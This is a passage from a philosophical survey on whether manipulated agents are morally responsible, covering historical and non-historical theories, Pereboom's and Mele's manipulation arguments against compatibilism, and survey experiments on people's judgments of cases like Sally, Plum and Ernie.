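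McKenna thinks we need a non-historical theory for children at this stage. He considers a child's first values "just dumb luck", so how she got them can't affect whether she is slightly responsible for acting on them. Their content matters instead, since some values are so objectionable that they would impair a child's moral agency.

Mele tests this idea by reversing Mike's story. Manipulators give Mickey a rascal's values overnight, and the next morning he gleefully does something unkind. It seems unfair to blame him, even though he was not responsible for his old values either. Mele notes that Mickey had learned from the consequences of his behaviour and sometimes changed it, so he had some control over those values, though not enough to be responsible for them. Mele's reasons for excusing Mike apply to Mickey too.

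A child who has always been a rascal is as unlucky in his values as Mickey, but he has not lost other values that would have restrained him. If that loss excuses Mickey, then history can matter from the very start of a person's moral life. Mele leaves open whether an instant agent with Mickey's psychology would be responsible. Haji's view allows that such an agent could be, because it requires the right sort of past only of agents who have a past.

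### Explaining away the verdict on Beth

None of this refutes a purely negative condition. To refute one, non-historical theorists have to argue that people like Beth and Sally are responsible, and explain why so many readers think they aren't.

On Frankfurt's behalf, McKenna offers several explanations of why Beth seems less responsible than Ann. Ann is responsible for having become industrious and Beth is not, and we may mistake this for a difference in their responsibility for today's work. We may also worry that holding Beth responsible means overlooking how badly the dean treated her. Or perhaps we are not imagining her vividly enough. If she insulted your child, and you could see that she understood morality as well as anybody, resentment might not seem misplaced.

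McKenna's fourth explanation is that we confuse deserving blame with being someone whom others should blame openly. Mele's appeal to the sweetest person we know invites this confusion, because we have good reasons to go easy on our grandmothers even when they are at fault. So does the version in which Sally soon gets her old character back, since reproaching her then would be like reproaching someone who has just died, which is pointless even if that person was blameworthy.

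These explanations preserve the sense that Beth is a victim and differs from Ann in some way. But most of them give reasons to withhold blame, so they don't explain why readers also hesitate to give Paul credit for his daughter's loan. The point about Ann applies to Paul and Pat too, since Pat made himself a devoted father and Paul did not. Yet it implies that Paul deserves as much credit as Pat for the loan itself, which a historical theorist will find hard to believe.

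Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, gives a more direct reason for blaming Beth. Following P. F. Strawson, he treats blame as a response to the ill will or contempt that a person's action expresses. Beth's blameworthiness therefore depends on whether she acted on considerations that she saw as reasons. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined having a disposition to turn on any radio that was off, although he saw nothing good about doing so. Talbert calls such states urges. A person would not be to blame for acting on an overwhelming urge that a manipulator gave her, because her action would reveal nothing about her judgments. The brainwashed soldiers in *The Manchurian Candidate* have a similar excuse, since their own values play no part in what they do.

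Beth's values, however, shape her judgments in the usual way. Suppose she deliberately injures Ann to hold back Ann's research. Talbert argues that if Ann may not blame Beth, she has to treat the injury as though a wild animal had mauled her, when a cool and reflective person hurt her out of contempt. It makes no difference whether this person is still the old Beth, because Ann is responding to whoever attacked her.

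Talbert also finds it implausible that Beth could go ten years without deserving praise or blame for anything. A historical theorist might say that she has an excuse only for a time, but the theorist would then have to explain what changes, since Beth already has an adult's understanding. Sally's thirty years as a killer raised the same problem, which Talbert avoids by denying that such people ever had an excuse.

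He adds that Chuck did not choose the character that made a merciless life attractive to him. This is a serious objection to anyone who excuses Beth because she did not make herself what she is, but Mele already rejects that reason.

Ann's injury is harder for a historical theorist to explain away. The theorist can agree that Beth's contempt is real, and that Ann has every reason to be angry and keep away from her, yet deny that Beth deserves blame. Whether this position is stable depends on what blame is. If blaming someone is just recognising and resenting her ill will, Talbert's conclusion follows almost at once. If blaming Beth also implies that she deserves to be worse off, Beth's past may be relevant to whether she deserves that. McKenna suggests that a defender of Frankfurt might have a different conception of responsibility from Mele's, which would explain why their intuitions differ.

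### Less blame instead of none

Some philosophers accept that manipulation matters but deny that it fully excuses the victim. Björnsson holds that a person is to blame for something if and only if it is morally bad and results, in a normal way, from her will falling short of what morality demands of her. His example is Billy, a father who leaves his small children alone to play golf. How much blame a person deserves may depend on how bad a will it took to bring the thing about.

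This gives Billy two partial excuses. First, moral demands depend on what people are capable of, and his implanted values may limit how well he can respond to his children's needs. Second, an ordinary selfish father has probably fallen short many times before, so his neglect today reflects a longer record of bad will. Billy has no such record, because the manipulators broke the normal connection between his earlier will and his present one.

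Björnsson therefore keeps the intuition that manipulation reduces Billy's blame, and explains away only the feeling that he is entirely innocent. A historical theorist can reply that history matters in a further way. Björnsson's account seems to imply that Billy and an instant agent with his new psychology are equally to blame, since the instant agent would be no more capable of caring about the children and, like Billy, would have no record of past failures. Yet someone who thinks history matters further may find it worse to blame Billy, because he was a good father until last night. This reply relies on a comparison with an instant agent, though, and Mele's own uncertainty about such agents is a reason not to put much weight on it.

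In *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, Cyr gives history a more direct role. He argues that people can be responsible even when their character is wholly a matter of luck, as it is when they first become responsible, and that manipulated people like Beth are not relevantly different. He concludes that history alone can't remove Beth's responsibility but can reduce it. He thinks a person is more responsible the more control she has, and that she has less control over an action if she had none over the character it came from. If Beth stays late to review a manuscript, she is responsible for it, but less than Ann would be. He says much the same about a despicable man who has a sudden religious conversion and then does something good.

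Cyr's position is open to objections from both sides. A historical theorist can say that Mickey differs from a child who was always a rascal because manipulators took away Mickey's better values, even though neither is responsible for the values he acts on. Frankfurt could ask why having shaped her character should give Ann more control over what she does tonight, since she and Beth are equally able to go home early. Having had more say in who she became seems to make Ann more responsible for her character rather than for what she does tonight.

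### A present feature that might excuse Sally

One can also accept that Sally is not responsible and explain this by her present condition. Matheson begins with Alice and Bob, two psychologically normal adults who perform the same action. We then learn that neuroscientists implanted the mental states behind Bob's action the night before. Bob now seems less responsible than Alice, and historical theorists say this is because those states are not really his. Matheson agrees that a responsible person must own the states she acts from, but he defines ownership without mentioning the past. On his account, a person owns a mental state if and only if it is part of, or partly grounded by, a coherent set of psychological states.

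A person can be coherent in this sense without being consistent, since someone who is torn about giving to charity can be responsible whether she gives or not. Matheson explains what coherence requires by imagining an ideal narrator who knows everything about a person's present psychology and tries to tell an intelligible story about why she acted. The story has to draw on her memories and plans as well as her immediate motive. Suppose a stage hypnotist gives Larry a desire to rob a bank and a desire to act on that desire. The narrator can say only that Larry robbed the bank because he wanted to and wanted to want to. Harry, however, robs banks regularly, and the hypnotist only makes his usual reasons more vivid on a day when he would otherwise have left this bank alone. The narrator can tell an intelligible story about Harry's robbery, so Matheson holds him responsible. An instant agent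 can also pass the test, because false memories can explain an action as well as true ones can.

Sally fails the test. She remembers a gentle life, which can't explain why she now has a killer's values. Matheson thinks she would be horrified by them, not merely surprised, and would probably believe she was seriously ill. If he is right, the clash between her memories and her motives excuses her, and the non-historical theorist has found the missing condition.

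Suppose, though, that the psychologists had also given her memories of a cruel life. The narrator's story would then make sense, and Matheson would hold her responsible. He thinks any reluctance to blame her comes from thinking about the sweet woman who went to bed. In his view, the killer is, at least for practical purposes, somebody else, and we can blame the killer without blaming the sweet woman if the sweet woman ever returns.

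Historical theorists can object that very little separates the two verdicts. In a note, Matheson accepts that a single false memory, perhaps of a religious conversion, would arguably be enough to make Sally responsible. The psychologists could then make their innocent victim blameworthy by implanting that memory too. The case of Sadie's surgeon raised the same problem for the reflection test.

### Whether the intuition is worth keeping

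Vargas (2006), in *On the Importance of History for Responsible Agency*, grants that people intuitively treat an agent's history as relevant to responsibility. He describes Octavio, who normally behaves like a gentleman but whistles at a woman in the street because a neurosurgeon has just secretly given him the desire to whistle and the desire to act on it. Vargas expects most people to excuse Octavio. He asks whether they have a good reason to, since he thinks a theory of responsibility should depart from common sense where common sense lacks a justification.

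Vargas bases his answer on what our practice of holding people responsible achieves. He thinks that, over time, it fosters certain capacities, including minimal rationality and sensitivity to moral reasons. On this view, a drunk driver's past matters because he had those capacities and knowingly gave them up, and blaming him encourages people to take better care of theirs. The past of a raccoon that raids the rubbish doesn't matter, because it never had these capacities. A manipulated person who has them now already has what the practice is meant to foster, so Vargas would hold her responsible. He would also blame the manipulator, since two people can be fully responsible for the same thing.

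Fischer and Ravizza argued that it would be odd if history mattered for drunk drivers but not for people who are responsive to reasons when they act. Vargas's account gives a principled basis for this difference. It puts the burden on historical theorists to explain why anyone should be blamed or excused based on the intuition about Octavio, but it doesn't show that the intuition rests on a mistake about his case.

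One candidate is the opportunity to shape one's own values. Talbert grants that Beth lost something valuable when the dean took this opportunity from her, but he denies that responsibility depends on it. A historical theorist can also question whether Vargas's standard supports his conclusion. Vargas requires only that the practice as a whole work better over time than the alternatives. Even if overnight value replacement became possible, it would presumably be rare, and excusing its victims would hardly discourage others from staying sensitive to moral reasons. A practice that made this exception might foster the same capacities just as well.

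## Whether the cases count against compatibilism itself

Compatibilists on both sides of the dispute about Sally assume that ordinary people could be responsible for their actions in a deterministic world. Incompatibilists use stories like hers to challenge that assumption. Their manipulation argument comes in many versions, but most follow this pattern:

1. A manipulated person who meets the conditions compatibilists have proposed is not responsible for what she does.
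2. There is no difference relevant to responsibility between her and an ordinary person in a deterministic world.
3. So ordinary people in a deterministic world are not responsible for what they do, and compatibilism is false.

Sally is a poor choice for this argument. Frankfurt's conditions can't distinguish her from an ordinary person, but a bypassing theorist can point out that ordinary people don't have their values replaced while they sleep. Incompatibilists therefore need a story without this difference, or a series of stories that makes it seem unimportant.

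### Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom, who doubts that anyone has free will, uses a series. His argument concerns what he calls basic desert. In this sense, a person deserves blame just because she did something she understood to be wrong, not because blaming her would do any good. Gregg Caruso sets out the 2014 version in *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*. In each of four cases, Professor Plum decides to kill a woman called White for personal gain, and succeeds:

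- **Case 1:** Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain states by remote control. Just before he starts to think about his situation, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. He would not have killed her otherwise.
- **Case 2:** Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason egoistically much of the time, intending that he would one day make this decision.
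- **Case 3:** Plum's community trained him to reason in this way, and finished doing so before he was able to prevent or change it.
- **Case 4:** Plum grew up in normal circumstances, in a deterministic universe, and reasons in the same way.

In all four cases Plum acts in character, since he is often selfish. His desire to kill is not irresistible, and he wants to be moved by it, as Frankfurt's early theory requires. He would have decided differently if he had expected much worse consequences for himself, and he usually acts on moral reasons when his selfish reasons for ignoring them are weak.

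Pereboom finds it intuitive that Plum is not responsible in Case 1, and he challenges compatibilists to find a relevant difference between any case and the next. He thinks it would be arbitrary to blame Plum in Case 2 merely because the neuroscientists did their work decades earlier. Case 3 replaces the programming with an upbringing. In Case 4 no other agent brings about Plum's decision, but Pereboom thinks this doesn't matter, because Plum would have the same excuse if a machine that arose by chance had done the neuroscientists' work. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in any of the cases. He thinks the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control causally determine the decision every time.

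### Ernie

Mele's zygote argument needs only the story of Ernie. The goddess Diana wants the result of a particular action, so she creates Ernie as a zygote in a woman called Mary, designing him to perform that action thirty years later. She can plan this because she knows the exact state of her deterministic universe and its laws. In the passage Fischer quotes in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, Ernie grows up mentally healthy and ideally self-controlled. He decides on the action after rational deliberation, and no unsheddable value motivates him. He therefore meets a version of the sufficient conditions for free action that Mele had offered to compatibilists.

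According to the argument, Ernie is not responsible for anything because of how Diana produced his zygote. But the origin of his zygote does not differ significantly from that of any normal human zygote in a deterministic universe. So determinism rules out responsibility. Mele doesn't accept this conclusion, because he is undecided about whether Ernie is responsible.

### Soft-line replies to Case 1

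In McKenna's terms, a soft-line reply to the manipulation argument rejects premise 2 by identifying a relevant difference, while a hard-line reply rejects premise 1 and accepts that the manipulated person is responsible. A philosopher can take a soft line on one case and a hard line on another, as Fischer is inclined to do in *Review of Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life, by Derk Pereboom*. He suggests that Plum does not act from his own mechanism in Case 1, because the neuroscientists have replaced his ordinary practical reasoning. In Case 2 they only gave him his starting dispositions, and he later took responsibility for the way he reasons, as everyone else does.

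In Case 1, the neuroscientists only briefly strengthen a tendency Plum already has. NFMR does not apply, because they have not radically transformed his values. The simple bypassing rule does apply, since the button gives Plum nothing to assess, but it also excuses the bank manager who turned down a loan after an upsetting remark at lunch.

Pereboom designed the case to create this difficulty. In an earlier version, the neuroscientists controlled Plum from moment to moment, and critics objected that he was hardly an agent. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom compares the new intervention to everyday influences. People behave worse after disappointing news, and they judge others more harshly when something smells disgusting, but we don't usually say that their reasoning is no longer their own. If Fischer says that Plum's reasoning is not his own, he may have to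 say the same about these people.

Pereboom also explains why Plum's desire is not irresistible. Suppose we could measure egoism in units, and the neuroscientists induce exactly 15, the minimum that will make Plum decide to kill White. If a good journal had just accepted one of his papers, it would have taken 16, so the 15 units would not have led him to kill her.

This makes a soft-line reply harder to give, but it also weakens the intuition behind premise 1. The more the button resembles bad news, the less obvious it is that Plum has a full excuse. Fischer suggests that if the urge was strong but resistible, Plum may be responsible but less to blame. A bypassing theorist can say the same, much as De Marco does about people whose manipulation falls between Carl's and Sally's. Demetriou raised a similar problem for the older version of the argument in *The Soft-line Solution*. She thinks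 that version is open to a soft-line or a hard-line reply, depending on how we interpret it.

Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, offers a soft-line reply that does not depend on Plum's values. He starts from cases where an intention causes the intended movement in the wrong way. Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a man's intentions from his brain and produces exactly the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. The man's body does what he intended, but only because somebody else decided that it should, so he is not acting intentionally. Buckareff argues that Case 1 has the same structure, since other people intervene in Plum's brain to guarantee the outcome, and that would mean Plum is not the agent of his decision either.

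The comparison is doubtful because Peacocke's neurophysiologist takes over after the man has formed his intention, whereas Pereboom's neuroscientists press the button before Plum starts reasoning and leave the reasoning to him. Buckareff extends his account to devices that carry out their designers' intentions, but this would not cover Pereboom's machine that nobody designed. He also limits his reply to direct manipulation, so Pereboom could restart the argument from Case 2.

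### Where bypassing stops making a difference

A bypassing condition does much better with Paul, whose values the scientists reversed overnight. Ordinary adults in a deterministic world assess new attitudes in light of what they already care about, and Paul had no chance to do this. Matheson nevertheless suspects that such conditions are ad hoc. Philosophers who think that people are sometimes responsible need one to get the verdicts they want, but impossibilists, who think that nobody is ever responsible, don't need one.

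In *Selective Hard Compatibilism*, Russell (2010) makes a related complaint using two imagined people who have the same capacities and deliberate and act in the same way. The first person's way of reasoning came from natural causes, while the second's was implanted by another agent. Neither chose their way of reasoning, so Russell sees no principled reason to hold only the first responsible.

Part of this complaint applies only to views that focus on the manipulator, since bypassing theorists excuse Natalie, whose values changed in a storm, as readily as they excuse Sally. Russell is right that nobody chooses the way of reasoning she starts with. But Sally already had values of her own, and the psychologists replaced them without letting her use them to judge the change. This distinguishes her from ordinary people, and a theorist can recognise the difference without having determinism in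 mind.

By the same reasoning, Ernie has no excuse. When Diana created the zygote, he had no values to lose and no capacities for mental control to bypass. He developed those capacities normally and used them for years. As De Marco and Cyr point out, bypassing views therefore can't distinguish him from anyone else in a deterministic world. Case 2 raises the same problem if the neuroscientists finished their work before Plum could assess anything.

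A compatibilist who relies on bypassing alone must therefore take a hard line on Ernie. She could avoid this by adding a condition about designers, but would then face the problems of manipulator-focused views. According to Fischer, Mele has indicated that compatibilists should reject the claim that Ernie is not responsible. So the charge that historical compatibilists must take a hard line somewhere is largely correct. But it is a serious objection only if holding Ernie responsible is much less plausible than holding an ordinary person responsible in a deterministic world.

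### Starting from the ordinary case

Fischer argues that Ernie's case isn't evidence against compatibilism, by telling the story without the goddess Diana. John and Mary conceive Ernie by accident, despite using contraception. Thirty years later he performs the same action and meets whatever conditions a compatibilist favours. Fischer is inclined to hold him responsible, and thinks that the circumstances of his conception are irrelevant. It wouldn't matter if John and Mary had wanted a baby, or a baby with particular traits, or even if they had timed the conception believing and intending that it would lead Ernie to perform this action. If none of this matters, Fischer sees no reason why the same intention should matter when it is Diana's.

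Someone who starts with Diana's case can make the same comparison in reverse and conclude that John and Mary's son is not responsible either. Fischer calls this a dialectical stalemate. The two stories may well be alike in every relevant respect, but that does not establish which verdict applies to both.

McKenna argued similarly against Pereboom in 2008. He started with Case 4, where an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible. If the cases don't differ in any relevant way, she should be equally undecided about Case 1. McKenna suggested that Case 1 might seem clearer than it is because our intuitions developed alongside our ordinary practices and may be indecisive in very different circumstances. He thought the best intuitive support for holding manipulated people responsible came from real people who change radically without foreseeing or controlling it,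 such as some new parents and religious converts. In *Resisting the manipulation argument* (2014), he still describes the judgment that radically manipulated agents are not responsible as attractive.

Pereboom replied by distinguishing two kinds of agnosticism. A confirmed agnostic thinks it is unclear whether Plum is responsible in Case 4 and considers the matter closed. A neutral inquirer is also undecided but is open to considerations that might settle the question, which for her could include Case 1. Pereboom thinks neutral inquiry is the more rational attitude, so we can't simply transfer our initial uncertainty from Case 4 to Case 1.

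He seems right about this, but a neutral inquirer should be just as open to learning from the story of John and Mary. If it convinces her that Ernie is responsible, she has a reason to reconsider her judgment about Plum. Pereboom accepts that a compatibilist can rationally reject his argument if her intuitions about the cases differ from his. The argument may still persuade people who are sure about Case 1 and unsure about determinism, though how many such people there are is an empirical question.

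### Explaining why Ernie seems to have an excuse

A hard-line reply is more convincing if it explains why so many people hesitate to blame Ernie. Fischer proposed such an error theory in 2017. According to De Marco and Cyr, he holds that our intuitions about manipulated people track their autonomy, and that a person can be responsible without being autonomous. Someone might see that Ernie's life follows Diana's plan, feel that he does not fully govern himself, and wrongly conclude that he is not to blame.

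This explanation is risky for a historical theorist, because if our intuition about Ernie is really about autonomy, Frankfurt can say the same about our intuition about Sally, and the main evidence for the historical view disappears. The theorist needs a reason to trust the intuition about Sally but not the one about Ernie. One possible reason is that Diana's plan seems to affect our intuition about Ernie more than the psychologists' plan affects our intuition about Sally. Many people still excuse Natalie, who has no manipulator, but without Diana, Ernie is just an ordinary person in a deterministic world, and whether such a person is responsible is the point in dispute. Pereboom would disagree, since he thinks Plum would be equally excused if a machine without a designer had manipulated him.

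Russell offers another explanation, which concerns who may blame the agent. He imagines a society in which the state has secretly engineered its citizens' ways of reasoning, and one morning tells them so. The citizens can still do everything they could do the day before, so Russell thinks they have every reason to go on holding one another responsible. But the authorities can't reasonably criticise people for decisions that the authorities control. Likewise, Diana couldn't reasonably blame Ernie, though his neighbours could. Russell adds that it would be unfair to such a person to refuse to treat him as responsible merely because of where his way of reasoning came from.

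This plausibly explains what would be wrong with Diana's blaming Ernie, but not why readers who did not design him also hesitate to blame him. Russell's view also implies that George's family may blame Sally, which historical theorists deny. They could accept his point about Diana and still deny this if they keep bypassing as a separate excuse.

Patrick Todd uses the same observation to argue against compatibilism. In his version, God designs a deterministic universe knowing that Ernie will kill Jones. God seems to lack the standing to blame Ernie, and Todd thinks the best explanation is that Ernie is not to blame. Matt King replies that if Ernie were blameless, nobody could properly blame him, so his blamelessness doesn't explain why it would be especially objectionable for God to blame him.

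### Whether determinism is what excuses

Even if a manipulated person has an excuse, incompatibilists must show that the excuse also applies to people who haven't been manipulated. Kearns (2011) presents a dilemma in *Aborting the zygote argument*. If the manipulation is what excuses the victim, she differs from an ordinary person in a deterministic world. If it isn't, incompatibilists should be able to tell a story that doesn't mention manipulation, in which determinism alone intuitively excuses someone. Kearns offers several such stories, and they don't produce the intuition that the person is excused.

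Todd answers that manipulation may help us notice the victim's excuse without being that excuse. Someone who rarely thinks about what causes her decisions may not see that the causes matter until one of them is a neuroscientist. Matheson objects that if we excused the victim because other people secretly controlled her, we lose our reason for excusing her once we learn that this control is irrelevant. Todd needs to explain why manipulation is still good evidence that the victim has some other excuse.

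Cases without determinism weaken Pereboom's explanation further. De Marco and Cyr adapt one from Mele, in which Paru was as sweet as Sally until manipulators changed her values in much the same way. She dislikes her twin neighbours, Peter and Pecker. Until the moment she decides, the past and the laws of nature leave it open whether she will kill Peter, kill Pecker or lose consciousness. She kills Peter. Paru seems to have as good an excuse as Sally, although nothing determined her choice. Libertarians, who believe that people sometimes act freely and that determinism would prevent this, therefore have to explain her excuse too. They can appeal to bypassing, as compatibilists can.

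Paru's case shows that people can reject responsibility in a value-replacement case for reasons unrelated to determinism. It does not show that determinism is compatible with responsibility, because Paru and an ordinary person in a deterministic world could be excused for different reasons. The same strategy works less well for Ernie's case. De Marco and Cyr know of only one detailed indeterministic case in which someone designs the agent from the start, and they think it is hard to build a version in which the agent meets libertarian conditions and still intuitively lacks responsibility. So Ernie's case remains the greater challenge to compatibilism, while Sally's and Paul's mainly bear on which kind of compatibilism to accept.

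Todd has also proposed a more modest argument, which requires only that Ernie be less to blame than he would be otherwise. If he is, Todd argues, determinism reduces everyone's blame, and compatibilism is false. Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney reply that a compatibilist can accept that determinism reduces blame, since people could still be responsible. Philosophers who think manipulation only reduces blame can also answer more directly that Ernie differs from the manipulated agents in their cases. Björnsson's Billy deserves less blame partly because he has no record of neglecting his children, and Cyr's Beth because she had no control over her new character. Ernie has lived with his character for thirty years and has had the usual opportunities to shape it, so neither reason applies to him.

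## Survey experiments on how people judge manipulated agents

Arguments about Sally, Plum and Ernie start from how readers are likely to judge them. Philosophers usually estimate this from their own reactions, but they can also ask people. Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen describe in *Experimental Philosophy* a growing practice of using empirical methods for philosophical purposes, often by studying the judgments of people with no training in philosophy.

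Surveys can show how common a verdict is, but they are more useful for finding out which part of a story produces it. Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, argues that reflection alone is a poor way to find this out. Two readers may imagine the same story differently, one picturing a damaged mind and the other a healthy one. People are also often wrong about which feature of a situation caused their reaction. Researchers can instead give groups versions of a story that differ in one detail and compare their answers. Björnsson, in *Outsourcing the deep self*, adds that philosophers disagree about the important cases and that their theories may have shaped their intuitions, so it is worth asking people who have no theory to defend.

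### A pill in the coffee

Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, ran seven experiments, each with 480 people recruited online in the United States. In one of their six stories, Cedric is having breakfast outside a Manhattan bistro, across from a businessman. A tourist who dislikes New Yorkers plans to kill Cedric and drops a pill from the top of a skyscraper into a cup of coffee at the table. The drug makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone. He knocks the table over on purpose, and Cedric falls backwards, hits his head and dies.

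Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the businessman was morally responsible for the death, brought it about of his own free will, deserved blame and caused it. The researchers averaged the four ratings into one score, on which 4 is neutral. The drugged businessman scored 3.52. In a comparison story, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman, who would rather kill someone than be scalded, does the same thing. In that story he scored 5.74.

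The scheming tourist with the drug differs from the pigeon in many ways, so the other six experiments added the differences one at a time. The table shows the average score across all six stories for the person in the businessman's position.

| What the experiment added to the tourist's role | Score with this feature | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Being human | 2.75 | 2.77 |
| Acting intentionally | 3.63 | 3.96 |
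| Foreseeing what the businessman will do | 4.20 | 3.92 |
| Intending what he does | 5.47 | 5.83 |
| Intending the death too | 4.87 | 5.44 |
| Achieving it by bypassing | 3.63 | 5.42 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because the businessman's state of mind also changes between experiments. For example, he is merely startled in the first row but means to kill in the last three. The differences in the first three rows were not statistically significant.

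The last row matters most for the bypassing theorist. In both versions the tourist wants Cedric dead and knows that his plan will work. In one he uses the drug, and in the other he drops a nut, knowing that the businessman will choose to kill rather than be scalded. The businessman intends the killing either way, but participants held him much less responsible when the tourist had produced the desire with a drug. The rating for free will fell the most, from 5.23 to 2.78, while the rating for blame fell from 5.30 to 3.61.

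Murray and Lombrozo also tested whether this effect occurs only with manipulation. They found that people often hold one person less responsible when someone else intends the same result, even if the second person could not have influenced the first. The tourist seemed less responsible when the businessman also meant to kill Cedric, although the tourist had already acted by then. The two experiments that involved bypassing were the only ones in which the influence was clearly stronger in one direction. In those, the tourist's role lowered the businessman's responsibility score far more than the businessman's role lowered the tourist's.

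They explain this by saying that people consider how firmly an outcome depends on someone's intentions. A person who wants something will usually find another way to get it if the first way fails, so the outcome would still happen in slightly different circumstances. With the drug, Cedric's death depends firmly on what the tourist wants and much less on what the businessman would normally want.

They think these results create a dilemma for the manipulation argument. Its first premise is that a manipulated person is not responsible, and its second is that this person does not differ relevantly from an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Among the cases in which the businessman intended the death, his average score fell below neutral only when the tourist had bypassed the businessman's normal reasoning. Determinism doesn't involve bypassing, so a story that makes the first premise plausible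 makes the second false. If the tourist only arranges the businessman's surroundings, the second premise is safer, but most people then reject the first.

This is a good objection to an incompatibilist who relies on what most people think. It is less damaging to Pereboom, who could say that people notice the businessman's excuse when there is a drug and overlook the same excuse when there isn't. He would still need a reason to think the excuse is the same. The scores are also less decisive than the dilemma makes them seem, since 3.63 lies between "somewhat disagree" and neutral. That average may mean that many participants were unsure, or that some blamed the businessman and others excused him.

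The experiment provides less evidence about the historical view. The drug gives the businessman one overwhelming desire and leaves his other values unchanged, so he resembles Judith, who woke up wanting to punch her friend, more than he resembles Sally. A non-historical theorist can excuse him on the same grounds as Judith. The experiment also had no version in which the pill fell into the coffee by accident, so the results don't show whether people would excuse the businessman as readily if nobody had meant to drug him.

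### Tumours and famines

Adam Feltz studied a similar question in 2013, using versions of Pereboom's four cases. Murray and Lombrozo report that participants rated direct manipulation, genetic programming, cultural training and plain determinism differently, although Pereboom finds no relevant difference between them. When Feltz replaced the intentional manipulators with a brain tumour, participants excused the agent significantly less. The average rating fell below the midpoint only when someone directly and intentionally manipulated the agent. Emotionally stable participants tended to regard manipulated agents as freer and more responsible than other participants did.

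Mele treats a tumour and a brainwasher alike, but Feltz's participants apparently did not, which gives some support to manipulator-focused views, at least as descriptions of how people judge. The result does not directly test Natalie's case, because the storm reversed her whole system of values, whereas Plum was already often selfish.

A manipulator's plans can reduce how much people blame those he manipulates, even when he changes nobody's values. Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality*, told 78 people about a government that destroys farm machinery and burns food stores, which causes a severe shortage. A group of industrial workers then hear that a nearby village has food, raid it and kill innocent people. Participants blamed the workers less when the government had planned the attack (4.35 on average) than when it had caused the shortage by accident (5.32). The workers knew nothing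 about any plan, and they faced the same shortage in both versions.

In a second study, with 334 people, the government always wanted the workers to attack a particular village. The workers attacked either that village or one on the opposite side of the country. Participants blamed them slightly less when they did what the government had planned, with an average of 3.89 against 4.27. Phillips and Shaw concluded from further studies that a matching plan makes the government seem to control the workers. They ruled out two other explanations, that participants simply moved blame from the workers to the government and that participants thought the workers were more constrained by their situation.

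This result is awkward for De Marco and Cyr, who thought it would be strange to excuse Sally only for the killing that the psychologists had planned. The participants drew a small distinction of this kind about the workers. They might not draw it about Sally, since the workers kept their own values and reasoned from them. But people's judgments evidently depend on more than bypassing. In Murray and Lombrozo's experiments, the tourist's intentions lowered the businessman's score by about half a point or less at each step, while bypassing lowered it by almost two points. An accurate description of these judgments would probably have to include both the manipulator's intentions and bypassing.

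### Sally's story

Only one set of experiments used Sally's own case. Some participants read about the kind woman whose values psychologists replaced overnight, and others read about a Sally who had become cruel without any interference. In both versions, Sally commits the same murder. In one experiment, 58 per cent of the first group denied that she was morally responsible for it, compared with 2.9 per cent of the second. In the first group, 53.7 per cent also denied that she deserved punishment, compared with 3.9 per cent in the second.

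This is the best survey evidence for the historical view, because Sally has a whole new set of values and acts on them wholeheartedly. Many non-philosophers evidently share Mele's verdict on her. But about a third of the people who read about the manipulation still held Sally responsible, as Frankfurt would, and another 9.3 per cent were undecided.

The researchers also asked whether participants excused Sally for killing George because they thought the psychologists had turned her into somebody else. They found that this belief did not explain the lower ratings, but the belief that she had less free will did. This result does not show why participants thought she had less free will.

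The comparison is difficult to interpret because the manipulated Sally had worked hard to become kind, while the other had become cruel. Earlier studies had found that people consider prior effort and character when they assign blame. The researchers acknowledged this difference but kept it because Mele's argument depends on a kind woman who comes to match a cruel one. A historical theorist can welcome the difference, since past effort is part of a person's history. But participants may also have been judging Sally's life as a whole, and been reluctant to condemn someone who had tried so hard to be good.

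Inherited responsibility further complicates the comparison. The philosophical dispute is about direct responsibility, but someone who simply hears that a woman made herself cruel and later killed her neighbour has no reason to distinguish the two kinds. He may hold her responsible for the murder partly because he holds her responsible for her cruelty. This could explain why almost nobody excused the unmanipulated Sally, but not why most people excused the manipulated one. Anyone who thinks the manipulated Sally is directly responsible still has to explain away the majority's judgment.

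It is also possible that participants responded to the clash between Sally's memories and her motives, as Matheson would expect. To test his account, researchers would need a third version of the story in which the psychologists also give Sally memories of having been cruel. If most people still excused her, his account would no longer explain the verdict.

### Bill and Dr Z

Sripada used a different story and reached a conclusion less favourable to historical theorists. In it, a scientist called Dr Z, who hates Mrs White, takes Bill from an orphanage as an infant and designs his upbringing so that he will grow up wanting to kill her. In the comparison story, another family adopts Bill before Dr Z can start, and Bill comes to hate Mrs White by chance. In both versions Bill deliberates calmly, kills her and wholeheartedly endorses what he has done. Of 240 participants, 91 per cent of those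 who read the comparison story agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will, but only 36 per cent of those who read the manipulation story did.

Participants also said whether they agreed with two further groups of statements. One group concerned corrupted information, for instance that Bill had acted on false beliefs about Mrs White or had never learned why killing is wrong. The other concerned his "deep self", for instance that the killing did not reflect the kind of person he truly is deep down. Sripada then used mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through others. Answers to the two groups of statements accounted for 82 per cent of the effect of manipulation on free will ratings, and the remaining effect was not statistically significant.

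In a second study, 120 people read the manipulation story with an extra paragraph explaining that Bill had learned right from wrong, knew the truth about Mrs White and had core values that permitted killing her. Now 66 per cent said he acted of his own free will. Sripada concludes that people excuse a manipulated agent if they think manipulation has damaged him psychologically, and otherwise tend to consider him free. If so, ordinary compatibilist conditions can explain the verdict, and the historical conditions that Mele and others have added are unnecessary.

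This last inference is too strong. Dr Z starts with an infant, so Bill has no earlier adult values to lose, and Mele's NFMR does not apply to him. People could hold Bill responsible and still excuse Sally. The extra paragraph also left part of the gap, since 66 per cent is well short of 91.

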